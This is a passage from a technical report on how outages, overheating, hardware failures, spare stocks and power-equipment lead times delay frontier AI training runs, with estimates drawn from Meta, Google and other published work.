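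An investigation can overlap with repairs, so it adds time only if it outlasts them. It may add nothing to a long repair, but if a six-hour blackout broke no equipment, a day of checking would be the largest part of the setback.

### When one building fails and when all do

Meta keeps each replica inside one building because the accelerators in a replica have to exchange data constantly, and a message between buildings takes about 30 times as long to arrive as one within a rack. Replicas exchange results with each other less often and tolerate the delay better.

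The same arrangement limits the damage when a building loses power. With three replicas in each building, an outage in one stops about 25,000 accelerators and leaves nine replicas running. If the outage lasts ten days, the run falls 2.5 full-cluster days behind. Almost no completed work is lost, because the running replicas still hold the current model and the other three can copy it when power is restored. If all four buildings depend on one power or cooling supply and that supply fails, the whole run stops. A ten-day outage then sets the run back ten full-cluster days, plus the time needed to repeat lost work and restart.

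A developer could get most of this advantage without Meta's recovery software by restarting an ordinary synchronous system from a checkpoint on the nine remaining replicas. It would lose the work since the last save and about ten minutes, which is small next to a ten-day outage. The run must be able to use fewer replicas, and everything it needs must be available outside the building that is down. Meta's system, for example, relies on outside services for scheduling and storage, and on a shared service that the replicas use to establish which of them are healthy.

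Meta has not shown that a run of this size can lose a whole building without trouble. Its full-scale test removed one replica. In smaller experiments on 256 accelerators, the engineers removed up to three replicas at once for as long as 4,000 steps, which would be about 22 hours at 20 seconds a step. The finished models were as accurate as those trained without interruption. Progress fluctuated in the short term, and the engineers smoothed it by making smaller adjustments to the model while replicas were missing, scaled by the square root of the share still running. With nine of 12 replicas, the adjustments would be about 13% smaller. The engineers acknowledge that these results may not hold at full scale, and an outage of several weeks would be much longer than any they tested.

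Separate buildings can fail together. In early 2026, winter weather affected liquid-cooling equipment at Abilene and took data center buildings offline for days, according to Insurance Journal (2026). This is the closest recorded case to a whole-site outage at a frontier AI site. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI scrap planned 600MW Abilene expansion* reports that two of the eight planned buildings were running training and other AI work by March. An estimate for a multi-building site therefore needs to account for the equipment the buildings share and for any weather or regional grid failure that could affect them all.

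### Training across distant sites

Spreading a run over several regions would protect it against the loss of an entire site. The difficulty is that ordinary training exchanges results at every step, which takes very fast connections. Google researchers developed a method called DiLoCo that needs far less communication. Each site, or "learner", trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, H, before sharing anything. If θ is the model at the start of such a period and θₘ is learner m's copy at the end, then the average change over M learners is

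Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θₘ)

The system treats Δ as the result of a single training step and uses it to update the shared model. This cuts total communication by a factor of H. But in the original method, no learner could continue until all of them had sent their results, so one failed site would still stop the run.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (April 2026) describes a method that divides a training run among groups of accelerators, called learners, so that the others can continue when one drops out. A central synchronizer collects the learners' changes and updates the shared model once a minimum number have reported and a short grace period for the rest has passed. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more data. A learner that drops out receives the current model when it returns. In simulations of a cluster with 2.4 million chips, the largest size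 tested, a single group that can drop failed parts spends 40% of its capacity on useful work, compared with 80% for eight learners and 86% for 16. At 150,000 chips, using eight learners instead of a single group raises the share from 88% to 98%.

These percentages are not comparable with Meta's. The Google team assumed that each chip fails once a year, or one failure every three and a half minutes across 150,000 chips, and that the system needs only tens of seconds to adjust. Meta's engineers expect fewer failures and a much slower recovery. The Google team also simulated only random failures of individual chips. It tested the loss of entire learners separately, and *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that training continued and the learners rejoined later.

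The team also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training ran more than 20 times as fast as it would have with conventional synchronization. In separate tests with Google's Gemma 4 models, those trained with the method averaged 64.1% accuracy, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training. But the 12-billion-parameter model is less than a hundredth the size of the one in Meta's test, and the team's physical experiments used thousands of chips, not hundreds of thousands.

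Douillard describes a single, tightly coupled system as the traditional way to train a frontier model, and OpenAI initially trained GPT-6 Astra at one site in Texas. A site-wide outage would presumably stop a run like that entirely. If a developer divided a run equally among four regions, losing one would slow the run by a quarter, provided that the synchronizer survived or had a copy elsewhere. The remaining sites would still have the current model, so even a slow restart at the damaged site would delay only that site's share of the work.

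## How many accelerators heat and electrical stress put out of use

Restarting at full capacity within hours requires nearly all the servers to still work. If heat or an electrical fault has broken some accelerators, the run may resume just as soon, but with less capacity until the developer repairs or replaces them. Operators rarely publish how many accelerators they lose when cooling fails at an AI site, so an estimate has to start from ordinary failure rates and add what engineers know about heat, automatic protection and wear.

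### Ordinary failures

In the log of Meta's job on about 32,000 accelerators, Salpekar and colleagues list 678 interruptions and attribute 78% of them to hardware. Faults in the accelerators' memory are the largest category, at 22.9%. Faults in PCIe devices, which include accelerators and other parts attached to the server's internal connections, account for 18.0%, and faulty computation for 7.4%.

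The job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, or about nine a day in all, so the list covers roughly 74 days. It includes 214 faults inside the accelerators. At that rate, about 3.3% of the accelerators would cause an interruption in a year, or 5.2% if every PCIe fault is also counted.

Many of those accelerators never needed replacing. Kim and colleagues separate failures that leave the hardware usable from failures that require a reset, a repair or a new part. A memory error, for example, can end a program but leave the accelerator fit to run the next one. Restarting on the same hardware resolved 73% of failures in a study of a 256-accelerator cluster, compared with 22.7% at ByteDance. Taking 73% off the lower figure and 22.7% off the higher one leaves about 1% to 4% of accelerators a year that need attention, or 3 to 11 a day in a cluster of 100,000. The true replacement rate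 is probably lower than this estimate, since some of these accelerators need only a reset.

Failure rates for whole servers are higher, because a server contains eight accelerators and many other parts. Meta had about 5.4 hardware interruptions per 100 servers a month. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM had hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month, and that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster of thousands of accelerators whose operator cut the daily failure rate from 2% to 0.1%, or about 3% a month, by targeting recurring faults. The three operators' figures are close, though they may count failures differently. Newer chips can be less reliable. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a finding that H100s have memory errors 3.2 times as often as the older A100s.

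Cooling accounted for two of Meta's interruptions, or 0.3%. This is evidence that cooling seldom fails in a well-run data center with working pumps and staff on duty, but it gives very little indication of how many accelerators break once cooling has failed, which an estimate of sabotage needs. The log also counts each interruption once, whether a single server overheated or a whole room did. Two cases would be too few to show the range of possible damage even if Meta had described them in detail.

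### What happens when the coolant stops

In most liquid-cooled servers, coolant flows through a cold plate, a metal plate attached to the chip. *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling* (Davis and Bizo, 2023) reports that cold plates typically remove 70% to 80% of a server's heat and fans remove the rest. If the coolant stops moving, the chip, the plate and the small amount of liquid inside the plate absorb the heat. Their temperature rises at roughly P/C, where P is the chip's power in watts and C is the energy needed to warm them by one degree.

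Because C is small, there is little time to react. *Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency*, a call for research from ASHRAE, an engineering society that publishes cooling guidelines, reports that an air-cooled server takes 5 to 10 minutes to respond to a change in cooling, while liquid-cooled servers at full load slowed down about 30 seconds after the flow stopped. The servers in that test had a design power of at most 160 watts. Each accelerator in Nvidia's GB200 has a design power of 1,200 watts, according to *Generative Design for Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling for Data Centers* (2026). If C were the same, 7.5 times the power would cut the 30 seconds to 4. Larger cold plates would lengthen that time somewhat, so 4 seconds is only a rough guide.

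Other sources give similar figures. *Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers* reports experiments in which a cooling failure could shut down a data center in less than a minute. Davis and Bizo expect protection to last seconds with ordinary cold plates, 30 to 60 seconds with cold plates whose coolant boils, and minutes with tanks that immerse whole servers. Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection* says a high-power chip can reach its limit in under a second. Vertiv, which sells backup power for cooling systems, gives no measurements to support this claim.

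Most cooling faults don't put accelerators out of use. Schneider Electric's *Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers* (2026) explains that redundant pumps or whole spare units usually take over. ASHRAE notes that in earlier tests, servers reached their temperature limit much sooner when all the pumps failed than when only some did.

### Slowing down and shutting off

Accelerators measure their own temperature and slow down, then shut off, if they get too hot. In an example from *Nvidia-smi GPU T.Limit/ GPU Shutdown T.Limit Temp*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, software slows the accelerator above 90 °C, the hardware slows itself above 92 °C, and the accelerator shuts off above 97 °C. The thresholds differ between models. A hardware slowdown at least halves the clock speed, according to Nvidia documentation quoted in another thread, *Nvidia-smi GPU target temperature / Maximum Operating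 Temperature*. Network equipment has similar protection. Some Nvidia switches shut off at 120 °C, according to NVIDIA's *Thermal Threshold Definitions*.

A chip produces less heat when it slows down, which delays overheating. If coolant stops flowing entirely, the temperature may still rise until the accelerator shuts off, but it then produces almost no heat. In a cooling failure, the developer therefore usually loses time rather than hardware. A few seconds' warning is too short for even a half-minute save, so the run will probably have to resume from an earlier checkpoint.

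Operators may also take working servers out of service temporarily. Nvidia's monitoring software has an optional check that withdraws a server when one of its accelerators gets hot enough to trigger a hardware slowdown. If a whole room overheated, the software could withdraw thousands of healthy servers at once. Nvidia's *Runbook* recommends confirming the fault by running the accelerators under heavy load for 15 minutes, but operators can test many servers at the same time, and the warning clears once temperatures return to normal. The withdrawals would therefore lengthen the restart without reducing the number of usable accelerators.

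Protective shutdown does not rule out hardware damage. An ASHRAE bulletin says that losing cooling "can be catastrophic" for very powerful chips and lists hardware damage from rapid temperature spikes as a primary concern, according to Data Center Dynamics' *ASHRAE publishes liquid cooling guidelines as chip power moves into uncharted territory*. Davis and Bizo write that losing coolant flow can slow chips, trigger a protective shutdown or damage chips, but they do not estimate how often each occurs. Vertiv explains that a shutdown protects the chip, while nearby memory, power regulators and storage may lack equivalent protection and stay hot for longer. Vertiv also claims that 30 seconds without cooling is enough to permanently damage a chip, which seems inconsistent with a chip shutting itself off within a second, unless that protection fails.

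A total blackout puts less stress on the chips than a cooling failure, because the chips stop producing heat as soon as the power goes out. Most data centers have batteries that keep the servers running through a power cut, but to save money they leave the cooling off until the generators start, which can take up to a minute. Davis and Bizo point out that an air-cooled room can usually tolerate this gap but servers with cold plates may not. They suggest putting the coolant pumps on battery power too.

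Leaks can do more damage than heat. According to Davis and Bizo, water inside a server quickly causes short circuits, which typically require replacing all of that server's hardware, and the water often spills onto other servers in the same rack. Repairs may require shutting down every server on the same coolant loop. But the damage is likely to stay local, because water ruins only the servers it reaches.

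### Heat and shortened life

An accelerator that survives overheating may still fail earlier than it otherwise would have. Engineers often estimate this effect with the Arrhenius relation, which comes from chemistry and describes how reactions speed up with heat. It makes the failure rate proportional to e^(−Eₐ/kT), where T is the absolute temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin. Eₐ, the activation energy, sets how strongly a particular kind of failure depends on temperature. Moving from temperature T₁ to a higher temperature T₂ multiplies the failure rate by

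AF = exp[(Eₐ/k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

Suppose an accelerator normally runs at 65 °C (338 K) and spends one hour at 97 °C (370 K), just below the shutdown threshold in the forum example. With Eₐ at 0.7 electronvolts, a common assumption for electronics, AF is about 8, so the accelerator ages about eight hours in that one hour, seven more than normal. At ordinary failure rates of 1% to 4% a year, seven extra hours of aging correspond to between one and three additional failures among 100,000 accelerators.

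The number of added failures depends on the activation energy (Eₐ), but not enough to change the conclusion. The acceleration factor (AF) is 2.4 at an Eₐ of 0.3 electronvolts and 26 at 1.1 electronvolts. Even an AF of 26 would add only about 11 failures.

Manufacturers rely on the formula to compress years of use into weeks of testing in ovens, and several slow kinds of damage inside chips, such as the movement of metal atoms in their wiring, do speed up with heat in roughly this way. But the formula applies only if the temperature is steady and the kind of failure stays the same as the chip gets hotter, which is no longer true if solder softens or a package warps. It also leaves out how fast the temperature changes, and ASHRAE reports that no one has published data on how fast coolant temperatures can safely rise in these systems.

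There is also little real-world evidence on the long-term effect of temperature. Liquid cooling should in theory make hardware last longer because it keeps temperatures steadier, but Davis and Bizo call this benefit "largely unproven". The Arrhenius relation is therefore most useful for showing that ordinary aging cannot explain the loss of hundreds of accelerators if the overheating is brief and automatic protection works. A loss on that scale would need another cause, such as failed protection, mechanical stress, a leak or an electrical fault.

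### Thermal cycling and sudden power loss

One such cause is thermal cycling. Chips, solder and circuit boards expand by different amounts as they warm up, so repeated heating and cooling strains the joints between them. The Coffin–Manson relation puts the number of cycles a joint survives at roughly

N = A × (ΔT)^(−q)

where ΔT is the temperature swing, A is a constant for the part, and q is about 2 for many solders and higher for more brittle materials.

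A shutdown that cools an accelerator from 97 °C to a room temperature of 20 °C changes its temperature by 77 degrees. If the temperature swings by 10 degrees in each ordinary training step, then with q = 2 the shutdown uses up as much of the joint's life as (77/10)² ≈ 59 steps, or about 20 minutes of training at Meta's 20 seconds a step. With q = 4, it uses up as much as about 20 hours of training. Both are tiny for hardware that should last years. But small swings may do almost no lasting damage because the material springs back, and in that case the comparison understates the damage from a shutdown.

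A shutdown and restart cools and reheats an accelerator's solder joints. Healthy joints should easily survive one more such cycle, but joints that have already cracked may not, so an outage can bring forward failures that would otherwise have come weeks or months later. This matters more at a site with 100,000 accelerators, where some parts are always close to failing. Repeated outages would add more cycles, although most of the weakest parts would fail in the first few.

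Sudden power loss can also interrupt a drive in the middle of a write, and a surge when the power returns can damage the electronics that regulate voltage. Recorded outages do not suggest that such damage is usually widespread. Harvard's cluster, for example, had only minor hardware problems after its 41-hour outage. This supports a low estimate of the damage but does not prove it, because computing centers of that kind use less power per rack than a frontier AI site.

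Some failures after an outage will involve no physical damage. In Meta's log, a software bug stopped drives from storing new data, and most kernel faults, which are failures in a server's operating system, went away after a reboot. Before ordering replacements, a developer would need to find out which of the unresponsive servers have damaged hardware.

### Wear from AI's own power demand

Power swings wear out equipment at AI data centers, and the strain is greatest during training, when hundreds of thousands of accelerators can raise and lower their power use together within milliseconds. A site can briefly draw as much as 50% more than its design capacity, according to one power equipment executive in allAfrica's *Zimbabwe* (2026), a version of Malik's Bloomberg report, which is based on interviews with more than three dozen power experts in the United States and Europe. Gas turbines at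 xAI's Colossus site in Memphis developed cracks, and cranks broke off natural gas engines at other sites. Some operators had to replace the batteries that smooth these swings after only months or even weeks.

Most of this damage affects the equipment that supplies the accelerators, not the accelerators themselves, but it could lead to accelerator damage. *AI数据中心用电新难题*, 董's Chinese summary of the Bloomberg report, relays a warning from the head of the safety testing company UL Solutions that cracked or worn equipment may cause arc flash, in which current jumps between conductors, and that this can destroy AI chips. The warning includes no count of chips lost this way.

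Wear matters when estimating the effects of sabotage mainly because it weakens the site's backup equipment. If batteries have worn out early, a brief grid fault could cause a full halt, and an outage that the design should have contained could spread. An analyst who assumes that backup equipment works as specified may therefore underestimate how much of a site goes down.

Ordinary wear also slows training when there is no sabotage. A person involved in financing data centers told Bloomberg that some are running only about 80% of the time. At that level, a run that needs 100 days of computation would take 125. The claim comes from one unnamed source and probably does not describe leading training sites, since Meta's job on 32,000 accelerators made progress 95% to 97% of the time. A developer whose site did run only 80% of the time would lose more time to ordinary wear than to most short attacks.

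### Silent data corruption and slow accelerators

Some faulty accelerators keep running and return wrong results without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. These accelerators may never appear in a count of broken hardware, but they can delay a training run more than accelerators that stop.

Numerical problems and silent corruption caused 37 interruptions in Meta's job, or 5.5% of the total. Salpekar and colleagues traced all of them to seven servers out of about 4,000. The investigations took from several hours to multiple days. In one case, 32 neighboring parameters in a 2-trillion-parameter model jumped to enormous values, and the engineers found the faulty server by working out which one had held them. Meta has since built a tool that runs a training calculation several times on one server, or on different servers, and checks whether the results match.

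No published evidence shows how often overheating turns a healthy accelerator into one that miscalculates. At Meta's rate, a cluster of 12,500 servers would have about 22 servers with accelerators that miscalculate over 74 days. Each such server at Meta caused about five interruptions, so if a cooling failure tripled their number, the 44 additional servers would cause about 230 more interruptions. At ten minutes per restart, the run would lose about 1.6 days, not including repeated work.

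If engineers discover that corruption entered the model three days ago, they may have to return to a checkpoint from before that point and repeat three days of work on the full cluster. A developer that keeps only its last three hourly checkpoints would have none old enough. After a serious overheating incident, a developer would have reason to keep older checkpoints longer and to test every server for consistent results before resuming. Those tests would add to restart time, but the servers could run them in parallel.

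Other damaged parts keep working correctly but slowly. *MCCL* (2026) cites evidence that slowdowns from network congestion last 72 minutes on average and that those from faulty hardware can last much longer. In synchronous training, a single accelerator running at half speed can nearly double the time every step takes. An accelerator whose cold plate no longer makes good contact could slow down this way because it would keep overheating. The Meta tool that locates stalled servers also finds slow accelerators by looking for those that spend the least time in each exchange of results, since the slowest one joins last and the others have to wait for it. Because engineers can find a slow accelerator quickly, it should delay the run far less than one that corrupts the model.

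### A range for planning

In a mild case, automatic protection works and there are no leaks or electrical faults. Overheating then breaks only a handful of accelerators, and most losses come from weak parts that fail during the shutdown and restart. If this brings forward one to three months' worth of ordinary failures, and 1% to 4% of accelerators ordinarily fail each year, the developer would lose about 0.1% to 1% of its accelerators. The failure rates are supported by evidence, but the number of months is an assumption.

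In a severe case, protection fails in some servers, parts around the chips are damaged, or there are leaks or electrical faults. A reasonable planning range is 2% to 10% of accelerators put out of use, but this is a judgment that no measurement directly supports. The lower end is twice the worst mild case, and the upper end equals losing every accelerator in one rack out of ten. Heat alone is unlikely to exceed this range, because each accelerator monitors its own temperature and shuts off independently of the others. A fire or flood could easily exceed it, so for those an analyst should count the accelerators in the affected rooms instead of applying a percentage to the whole site.

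| Case | Share of accelerators lost | Out of 100,000 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary failures during a 100-day run | 0.3% to 1.1% | 300 to 1,100 | Estimate from failure records |
| Mild: protection works | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 | Estimate from ordinary failure rates |
| Severe: protection fails in places, or leaks or electrical faults occur | 2% to 10% | 2,000 to 10,000 | Judgment, without direct measurements |

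The share of servers affected can be much larger than the share of accelerators. If 1% of accelerators fail at random, the chance that all eight in a server still work is 0.99⁸, or about 92%, so nearly 8% of servers have at least one broken accelerator. If 10% fail at random, 57% of servers do. A leak or a local cooling fault would concentrate the damage in fewer servers. When the damage is scattered, technicians can combine working accelerators from several servers where the design allows it, but until they do, the working accelerators in damaged servers are out of use too.

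## Spare hardware, replacement times and running at reduced size

A developer that loses 1,000 accelerators can resume at full speed if it has 1,000 working spares nearby. Without them, the run has too few accelerators until replacements arrive, and the shortage may also leave many working ones idle. Losing one major piece of power or cooling equipment can idle a whole site, even if all its accelerators are intact.

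### Where replacement accelerators come from

*AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026), a paper on a simulator for planning training clusters, describes three layers of spare servers. A training job first uses warm standbys, perhaps 16 for a job that needs 4,096 servers. It then draws on a working pool of idle servers, and finally on a spare pool of servers whose other work has to stop first. If all three layers run out, training stalls until servers return from repair.

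In the simulated example, automated repairs took two hours on average and manual repairs two days. Because servers returned quickly, 64 spares beyond the required 4,096 servers were enough, and adding more hardly shortened training. These values are illustrative, although the researchers validated the simulator with failure data from Meta.

Repairs that quick depend on parts already on site. Once those run out, technicians have to wait for the supplier. Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues (2025), in *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism*, assume three to five days for a hardware repair and note that this may be too short for chips in high demand. An order for thousands of accelerators would probably take longer.

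A large developer's biggest reserve is the accelerators it uses for other work. During reinforcement learning, for example, some machines generate the model's practice attempts while others train on them. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) describes a way to replace training machines with generating ones. It works only if the machines are identical, in the same data center and don't have to work in lockstep. Replacing 10,000 damaged accelerators would take only about 0.6% of OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025, but most of that capacity was at other sites, so someone would have to move the servers or the run.

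### How many spares developers hold

Documented spare ratios range from less than 1% to about 12%.

| System | Spares | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, job on 1,024 servers | 4 servers | 0.4% |
| Simulated job on 4,096 servers | 64 servers | 1.5% |
| Lablup, jobs on 60 servers | 3 servers | 4.8% |
| Meta, whole spare racks only | 22 of 256 racks | 8.6% |
| Google Ironwood, four jobs of 32 cubes | 16 of 144 cubes | 11% |
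| Meta, spares in every rack plus spare racks | 8 of 72 accelerators per rack, 1.4% of racks | 12% |

Much of the difference comes from the size of the unit that has to be replaced. ByteDance can swap single servers. Google's Ironwood system groups its chips into cubes of 64. Meta's newer racks contain 72 accelerators that work closely together, so one fault can take a whole rack out of the run.

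*Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs* (Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani, 2026) gives the failure rates behind Meta's ratios. Each rack has 36 trays. Each tray fails about once in 20,000 hours, and the rest of the rack fails about once in 10,000, so a rack has a fault roughly every 22 days. With an average repair time of 24 hours, about 4.4% of racks are down on average, or 11 in a group of 256. The 22 spare racks are twice that number, which leaves room for days when more racks than usual are down.

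This reserve depends on fast repairs. If repairs took a week because spare parts had run out, ordinary failures alone would keep about 24% of racks down, assuming that one fault makes a rack unusable. A developer that uses up its spare parts repairing damage from an attack could therefore lose more capacity to ordinary failures in the following weeks.

A cluster can also have fewer usable spares than its server count suggests. Lablup had three more servers than its largest jobs needed, but operators often used that margin to keep problem servers out of training. Location can also limit which spares a job can use. On Google's early systems, a job for 128 chips needed 128 idle chips next to one another. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports that optical switches now let a job use blocks of chips, called cubes, from different parts of the system.

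### Why these stocks run out when many chips fail together

At ByteDance, Wan and colleagues estimate a server's daily failure rate, calculate how many servers are likely to fail together if failures are independent, and keep enough standbys to cover 99% of cases. The number of standbys grows more slowly than the job because random variation matters less in a large group. A job on 128 servers needs two standbys, and one on 1,024 needs four. With the same method and failure rate, a run on 12,500 servers would need roughly 18 to 26.

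The calculation is sound for ordinary failures but doesn't cover faults in shared equipment. One failed network switch at ByteDance removes 32 servers at once, but only four are on standby. Wan and colleagues treat this as a catastrophic case in which training waits while the system prepares more servers. Heat, leaks or electrical faults can affect far more servers. If they disabled 2% to 10% of a 100,000-accelerator cluster, the developer would lose at least 250 to 1,250 servers, or about 10 to 70 times its standbys. Even 100 broken accelerators could exhaust the standbys if each were in a different server.

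An event that damages the cluster may damage the spares too, since they usually share its power and cooling. Keeping eight spare accelerators in every rack protects Meta better against scattered failures than relying on spare racks alone, but less well against concentrated damage. A rack can continue after up to four of its trays fail, and Meta gets about 2% more useful output. But if an entire rack is lost, its own spares are lost too, and this layout has only about four spare racks in each group of 256, compared with 22 when Meta relies on spare racks alone.

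### The shortfall rule

Let d be the share of the run's accelerators that are out of use, and s the share that working, compatible spares can replace. If s is at least as large as d, the run continues at full size. Otherwise its capacity until replacements arrive is

Capacity = 1 − (d − s)

and over t days it falls behind by (d − s) × t full-cluster days. If 5% of accelerators are out of use, spares cover 2% and replacements take 30 days, the run continues at 97% and loses 0.9 full-cluster days.

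This is the best case, because it assumes that the software can use every remaining accelerator. Many systems need complete replicas. Salpekar and colleagues would prefer many small replicas, so that each failure removes little capacity, but every replica has to hold the whole model in memory. They settled on 10 to 20, so losing one removes 5% to 10% of capacity. If a run has R equal replicas and technicians can regroup the working servers freely, the number of replicas lost is R × (d − s), rounded up. In the example, a 12-replica run with a 3% shortfall would lose one replica, or 8.3% of its capacity. Over 30 days it would lose 2.5 full-cluster days instead of 0.9.

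Without regrouping, scattered damage can stop nearly everything. If a group of n accelerators stops whenever one of them fails, and failures are random, the share that stops is

1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

This gives 6% for groups of 64 and a failure rate of 0.1%. In simulations by Arfeen and colleagues, the loss reached nearly 10%. For a replica of 8,192 accelerators, the result is almost 100%, so if 0.1% of accelerators failed at random, all 12 of Meta's replicas would probably stop until spares arrived or technicians regrouped the servers.

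Regrouping is also limited because each of Meta's replicas has to stay inside one building. If all four buildings were 1% short, each could form only two of its three replicas, and the run would lose a third of its capacity. Keeping a few spares in every building, or moving some servers between buildings, would prevent this.

Newer software comes closer to the simple rule. A system designed by Arfeen and colleagues lets a damaged group continue with fewer accelerators and a smaller share of the data. They simulated a run on about 32,000 accelerators, in racks of 32, with five-day repairs. A system that dropped whole replicas needed 90 spare racks to train without pausing, while theirs needed 16, or none if damaged racks could draw extra power to keep up with the others. They tested the software itself on only 16 accelerators.

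*ElasWave* (2025) describes software that spreads a failed server's work across the remaining ones. In a test with one server lost, it trained a 34-billion-parameter model 60% faster than software that dropped whole replicas of the model.

Google used a related method to train Gemini 2.5, a frontier model. When part of the system failed, the run continued on the remaining groups of chips at about 97% of normal speed, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Each adjustment took tens of seconds, compared with ten minutes or more when the run had to wait for healthy machines. These were local failures, so the 97% figure does not measure how the run would perform with a tenth of its chips missing.

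A run with fewer replicas processes less data in each step unless the remaining ones take on more. If the developer insists on the original amount of data per step and the software can't redistribute the work, even a small shortage of replicas stops training until enough replacements arrive.

### Replacement times for power and cooling equipment

Spare accelerators don't help a site that can't power or cool them. The American Security Project describes a fully fault-tolerant data center as one that duplicates the entire system, including power, cooling and AI hardware. A site with fewer backups may lose some or all of its capacity while it waits for a major part.

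The longest waits are for large power transformers, which change the voltage between the grid and the site. The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines*, published in July 2026, gives a US average of about 128 weeks, which the law firm Foley & Lardner traces to a survey from the second quarter of 2025. The research firm Wood Mackenzie found that the average rose from about 78 weeks in early 2022 to 127 at the end of 2023. It then changed little, although waits for the largest units may have kept growing. Analysts at PwC put those waits at up to four years, pv magazine (2026) reports.

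Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives shorter minimum times and forecasts a large increase in factory capacity in 2026. The available figures for smaller equipment come from less authoritative sources, the consultancy Simple Thread's blog post *The Equipment Doesn't Wait for the Approval* and the equipment vendor Giga Energy.

| Equipment | Reported wait | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Large power transformers | About 128 weeks on average, three to five years for the biggest | The Next Web |
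| Large power transformers | Over 12 months for most, over 24 for the largest | Rystad Energy |
| Transformers that connect power plants to the grid | 144 weeks on average | Foley & Lardner |
| Smaller transformers | 30 to 50 weeks for standard designs | Simple Thread |
| Smaller transformers for data centers | Over 40 weeks | Giga Energy |
| Switchgear, which routes power and isolates faults | About a year | Simple Thread |
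| Switchgear | Some suppliers booked through 2028 | The Next Web |
| Gas turbines from one manufacturer | Delivery between 2028 and 2030 | Simple Thread |

The turbine figure applies to power plants. For backup diesel generators and chillers, an analyst should get current quotes instead of using the turbine or transformer figures. All these waits are for new orders, and installation and testing add to them. Repairing the damaged unit, or using a spare or a unit from elsewhere, may avoid most of the wait.

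### What shortens or lengthens the wait

A 128-week wait is several times as long as a frontier training run, so a developer has good reason to look for other sources of equipment.

A company that uses the same transformer design at ten sites can protect all of them against a single failure with one shared spare. The spare helps less if several sites lose equipment at once, and it works only if it matches the site's voltage and connections and the company can transport it there.

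Another option is to divert equipment from sites under construction. American Security Project estimated that 60% of the data center capacity planned for 2027 had stalled as of May 2026. Some stalled projects may already have equipment they can't yet use, but others have stalled because they lack it. Giga Energy describes late buyers looking for other customers' canceled orders. Diverting a unit could save a training run months but would delay the site that was going to receive it.

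Temporary generators can replace lost grid power, but not failed cooling or damaged switchgear inside the site. They also have to tolerate the rapid power swings of AI training. Even a partial supply can greatly reduce the setback. Suppose a site would otherwise be down for 180 days, but temporary generation restores 60% of its capacity after 30 days. The run then loses those 30 days plus 40% of the remaining 150, for a total of 90 full-cluster days. The training software must be able to run on the smaller cluster.

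Governments can also move a site to the front of the queue for replacement parts. Harris and Harris expect special authorities to shorten waits for important parts considerably, although they think the remaining downtime could decide a race. Priority works best when a suitable unit already exists or is in production.

Dependence on foreign suppliers could lengthen replacement times. Wood Mackenzie found that domestic factories met only 20% of US demand for transformers. IAPS warns that reliance on Chinese components gives adversaries a chokepoint, and Harris and Harris expect China to delay shipments quietly if it wants the parts for its own projects. Such delays would come when a US developer most needed replacements.

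### How reliable is the Gladstone estimate?

The estimate of six months to a year for a $2 billion site comes from one security lead's answer to a question about one scenario. Harris and Harris redacted the details of the scenario and the rest of the answer, so readers can't tell how much of the time was for delivery and how much for repairs, or whether the security lead had checked with a supplier. He knew the site, which gives his answer some weight, but the estimate was not a measured recovery time.

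Perrigo's TIME article, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, repeats the range and adds that the report's authors had heard of an attack on a component at a similar data center that would have shut the facility down for months if it had succeeded. This supports the concern but doesn't confirm the estimate, because the attack failed and no one had to make the repair.

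Published lead times make the security lead's range of six months to a year plausible for a site that has no backup and has to order major electrical equipment. Every wait in the table is longer than six months, and the wait for switchgear is about a year. The lead times don't show which equipment he had in mind or whether his site would need a new order.

The setback would be shorter than estimated if the site had a usable spare, could repair the damaged part, or could bring some capacity back early. It would be longer if the site needed a new large transformer and faced the current average wait, if several parts failed together, or if a supplier withheld replacements. Harris and Harris say that many critical components are on multi-year back order, so a site that had to order one would wait more than a year.

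They also report a special forces operator's view that simple, cheap additions could block the lowest-cost variants of the attack. Such additions reduce the chance of damage but don't shorten the repair if an attack succeeds. An analyst should therefore treat the range as the repair time for an unprotected site, not as the expected loss at every site.

Whether a run can continue after losing a site also depends on the site's size. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) puts the full cost of a server with eight H100s at about $250,000, including networking and storage. If the $2 billion includes the computers, it would pay for at most about 64,000 H100s. A run on 100,000 accelerators would then need more than one such site, and might be able to continue at reduced size after losing one.

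### What spares cost compared with idle accelerators

Patel and Nishball estimate that a rack of 72 of Nvidia's GB200 accelerators costs about $3.9 million with networking and storage. Keeping 2% spares for a 100,000-accelerator run would take 2,000 accelerators, which would fill 28 racks and cost about $109 million. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that owning a GB200 costs the largest buyers $1.86 an hour, compared with a retail price of $4.00. At $1.86 an hour, the spares cost about $33 million a year, and leaving all 100,000 accelerators idle costs about $4.5 million a day.

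Whether the spares are worth their cost depends on how much a shortage stops. Consider a developer that would otherwise be 2% short:

- If the whole run has to stop, the spares pay for themselves after about 7 days of shortage a year.
- If the run loses one of 12 replicas, they pay for themselves after about 88 days.
- If the software can use every remaining accelerator, they have to replace missing ones all year, because an idle spare costs as much as a missing accelerator.

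Flexible software therefore weakens the financial case for holding spares. Developers can also lower the cost of spares by giving them other work until the run needs them, as in Pattabiraman and colleagues' spare pool. The calculation leaves out the value of finishing sooner, which could justify a larger reserve in a close race.

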